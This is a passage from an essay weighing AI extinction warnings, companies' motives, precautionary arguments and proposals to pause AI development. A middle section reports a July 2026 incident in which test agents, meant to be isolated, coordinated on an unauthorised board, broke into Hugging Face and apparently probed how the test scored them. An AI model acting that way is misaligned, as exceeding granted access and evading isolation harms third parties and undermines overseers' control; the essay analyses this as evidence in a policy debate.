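Ball thinks the public has accepted the warnings too easily because they come from people who make the technology. He accuses the industry of setting the terms of the debate, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Jecker and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, because AI companies earn money from the systems whose ethics they write about. They cite a finding that authors with industry ties published 71% more scholarly work on AI ethics than academics did.

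Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much from talk of extinction. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually tried to make their products seem less dangerous. Frightening the public would also be risky, since frightened voters tend to ask for regulation. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about risks, which a company that wanted people to be afraid would have little reason to do.

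The record may be mixed. A company can benefit from a vague impression that its product is immensely powerful and still want to suppress a specific report that the product is unsafe. It might also welcome rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

The companies' motives don't determine whether the danger is real, but they matter when people have to take the companies' word for it. A fire-alarm salesman may exaggerate the risk of fire, but the wiring he points to may still be dangerous. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company would warn you about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. Its warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. If someone with nothing to gain would also warn you 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 10% of the time if it were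 not, her warning should raise your estimate to 50%. If the company would give the same warning whether or not the danger existed, you should ignore the warning and keep your estimate at 10%, because the company's bias is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

Scepticism about motives also has to apply to everyone. Huang, who put the risk at 0%, sells the chips that AI companies need. Bengio says many opponents of regulation have a financial interest in moving fast. Uuk, one of the philosophers who defend the warnings against the charge that they are a distraction, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause. Hinton left Google that year to speak more freely, so profit is a poor explanation for his warnings, though he could still be wrong.

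Ball's doubt about expertise is more useful than his suspicion of motives. People who build AI systems know how they train them, but this doesn't make them experts on how governments or economies would respond to a crisis. Their forecasts of AI itself have also been poor. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, expected such abilities to be decades away. He treats this as a reason for humility. It is also a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as much as those of doom, especially since the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress.

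### Is the danger credible?

A precautionary principle applies only when people know enough about a danger. The 1974 warning about spray cans suggested two tests of whether they do. Someone should be able to explain how the harm would happen, and the evidence for it should be better than the evidence for the opposite danger.

The argument about misdirected goals passes the first test, although less well than the warning about the ozone layer did. Chemists could check each step from the spray can to the stratosphere, but nobody can yet observe a superintelligent system. Bengio relies partly on a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which he says is far too high for a comparison with Pascal's wager. He is right that people who accept 5% are not multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but the figure is a collection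 of intuitions. In a 2022 survey, the median answer was 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could do such harm, so one would expect its figure to be lower than the overall one.

The second test is harder to apply, because AI might also help to prevent a catastrophe, perhaps by speeding up vaccines or clean energy. But specialised systems could deliver many of these benefits, while the danger comes mainly from general systems that nobody can control. The benefits therefore do not cancel the danger the way the two stories about the virus laboratory cancelled each other. The evidence justifies research, monitoring and preparation, but not yet every measure that people have proposed, because drastic measures require stronger evidence.

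#### What the agents did in July 2026

A more concrete case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, could break into computers. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scoring them.

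People who warn about superintelligence had predicted smaller failures of this sort. The agents pursued a narrow goal by gaining access that nobody had given them, as one would expect from the second step of the argument. Many of them did so, despite barriers meant to keep them apart. Anyone who believed that developers could easily confine such systems should now be less confident.

The incident was serious, but it adds little to the evidence for the later steps. The agents were not superintelligent, and METR's findings do not suggest that they were trying to harm people. They were also taking a hacking test, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights.

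The incident also provides evidence about whether people would have a chance to step in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. People did notice and respond, as Richards and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI discovered its own systems' role only a week after the attack ended, and a more capable system might do much more in a week.

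### Would Jonas stop?

*Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 call for a six-month pause because he thought the proposal was too weak. He expects that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He wants a worldwide moratorium with no end date, limits on computing power, a record of every specialised chip sold, and air strikes on data centres that break the rules.

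Henriques says that he lacks the technical knowledge to judge Yudkowsky's prediction, so he relies on the principle that the bad forecast takes priority. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, everyone dies and no later generation is born. Stopping development when the enthusiasts are right would lose only some technological progress and some competition between companies. On this view, the possibility of extinction is reason enough to pause.

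Henriques badly underestimates the harm of stopping. An indefinite moratorium could lead to the deaths of people whom later medicines would have saved, perhaps many millions of them. Jonas might still accept those deaths, since he refused to stake humanity's existence on any improvement, but he would have to acknowledge them. Henriques also requires too little evidence for the forecast. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid something, the moratorium would be forbidden too, because enforcing it with an air strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a nuclear war.

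On a more careful reading, Jonas's answer is conditional. The misdirected-goals argument and the events of July 2026 make the forecast of disaster at least arguably credible. If it is credible, Jonas's ban on wagers forbids companies to build superintelligence for the sake of wealth or longer lives, so he would reject the trade-offs in Bostrom's and Jones's models. But when humanity is at risk whatever people do, his imperative requires them to take the course that endangers it least. Jonas would support a stop that countries agreed on and could verify, as long as stopping did not create a comparable danger. He would find it much harder to support a stop that depended on bombing.

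#### A legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues draw a more moderate conclusion from international law. They argue that the precautionary principle has become one of its general principles and now covers any existential risk that is scientifically uncertain. They say this principle and the human right to life together oblige governments to regulate AI to reduce the threat of extinction.

Governments could dispute the first step, since Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle legally requires. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", but almost everything carries some risk, including regulation. Their argument works only if the danger is credible. If it is, a duty to regulate is plausible because each government could choose how to meet it, for example by making safety tests compulsory without closing any laboratories.

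Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators should eliminate the worst of the worst cases, could lead to stronger measures. If the worst case of building superintelligence is extinction and the worst case of stopping is a few decades of slower medical progress, the principle favours stopping. But if stopping could also lead to extinction, the two worst cases are equally bad and the principle favours neither choice.

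### Rivals and late cures

People who think stopping is dangerous usually argue that if American companies stop, Chinese ones may continue, and the country that builds superintelligence first might dominate the other. Bengio shares the fear of a world ruled by autocrats. But he points out that a system nobody controls would threaten both countries, so neither should want the other to make a mistake.

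The argument that rivals would carry on is much stronger against one country or company stopping alone than against all of them stopping together. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be the first to build a superintelligent system, and only the first system matters. The careful company's system would carry a 5% risk of extinction and the careless company's a 15% risk, so the average risk is 10%. If only the careful company stops, the risk rises to 15%. If both stop for long enough to halve the danger of each system, the average risk falls to 5%.

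An agreement works only if each side can check what the other is doing, and Bengio admits that this is difficult because software is easy to hide. He sees more hope in the specialised chips, which few companies make. Engineers might design them to run only approved programs, although this would fail if somebody learned to train advanced AI with much less computing power. He also thinks that poorer countries would need a share of AI's benefits to have a reason to sign.

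Stopping would also delay cures. Bengio thinks it may be worth slowing down, even if we "find the cure for cancer a bit later", and says that a medicine that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk that everyone would die. Whether he is right depends on the size of the risk, which he does not give. If the estimates of 5% or 10% are roughly right, a year's delay that resulted in one million deaths could be justified even if safety research in that year reduced the risk only slightly. If the risk is closer to one in a million, such a delay would cause more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent.

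In autumn 2026, Coxon complained that the companies were racing. Amodei wants to slow the race without ending it, and according to the news agency ANI he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. This makes sense for a company that fears careless rivals, because it can admit evaluators without falling behind but would probably fall behind if it slowed down alone.

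President Trump refused to slow AI down and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" it. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Refusing to slow down is reasonable if the danger is negligible or if any American restraint would give China the lead. But fear of losing the lead is no reason to reject a verified agreement with China, and the claim that the danger is negligible needs evidence as much as Hubinger's 10% estimate does.

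Independent evaluators could supply some of that evidence by looking for the failures that the warnings predict and reporting when they do not occur. But their work would be of little use if a company could launch its system whatever they found.
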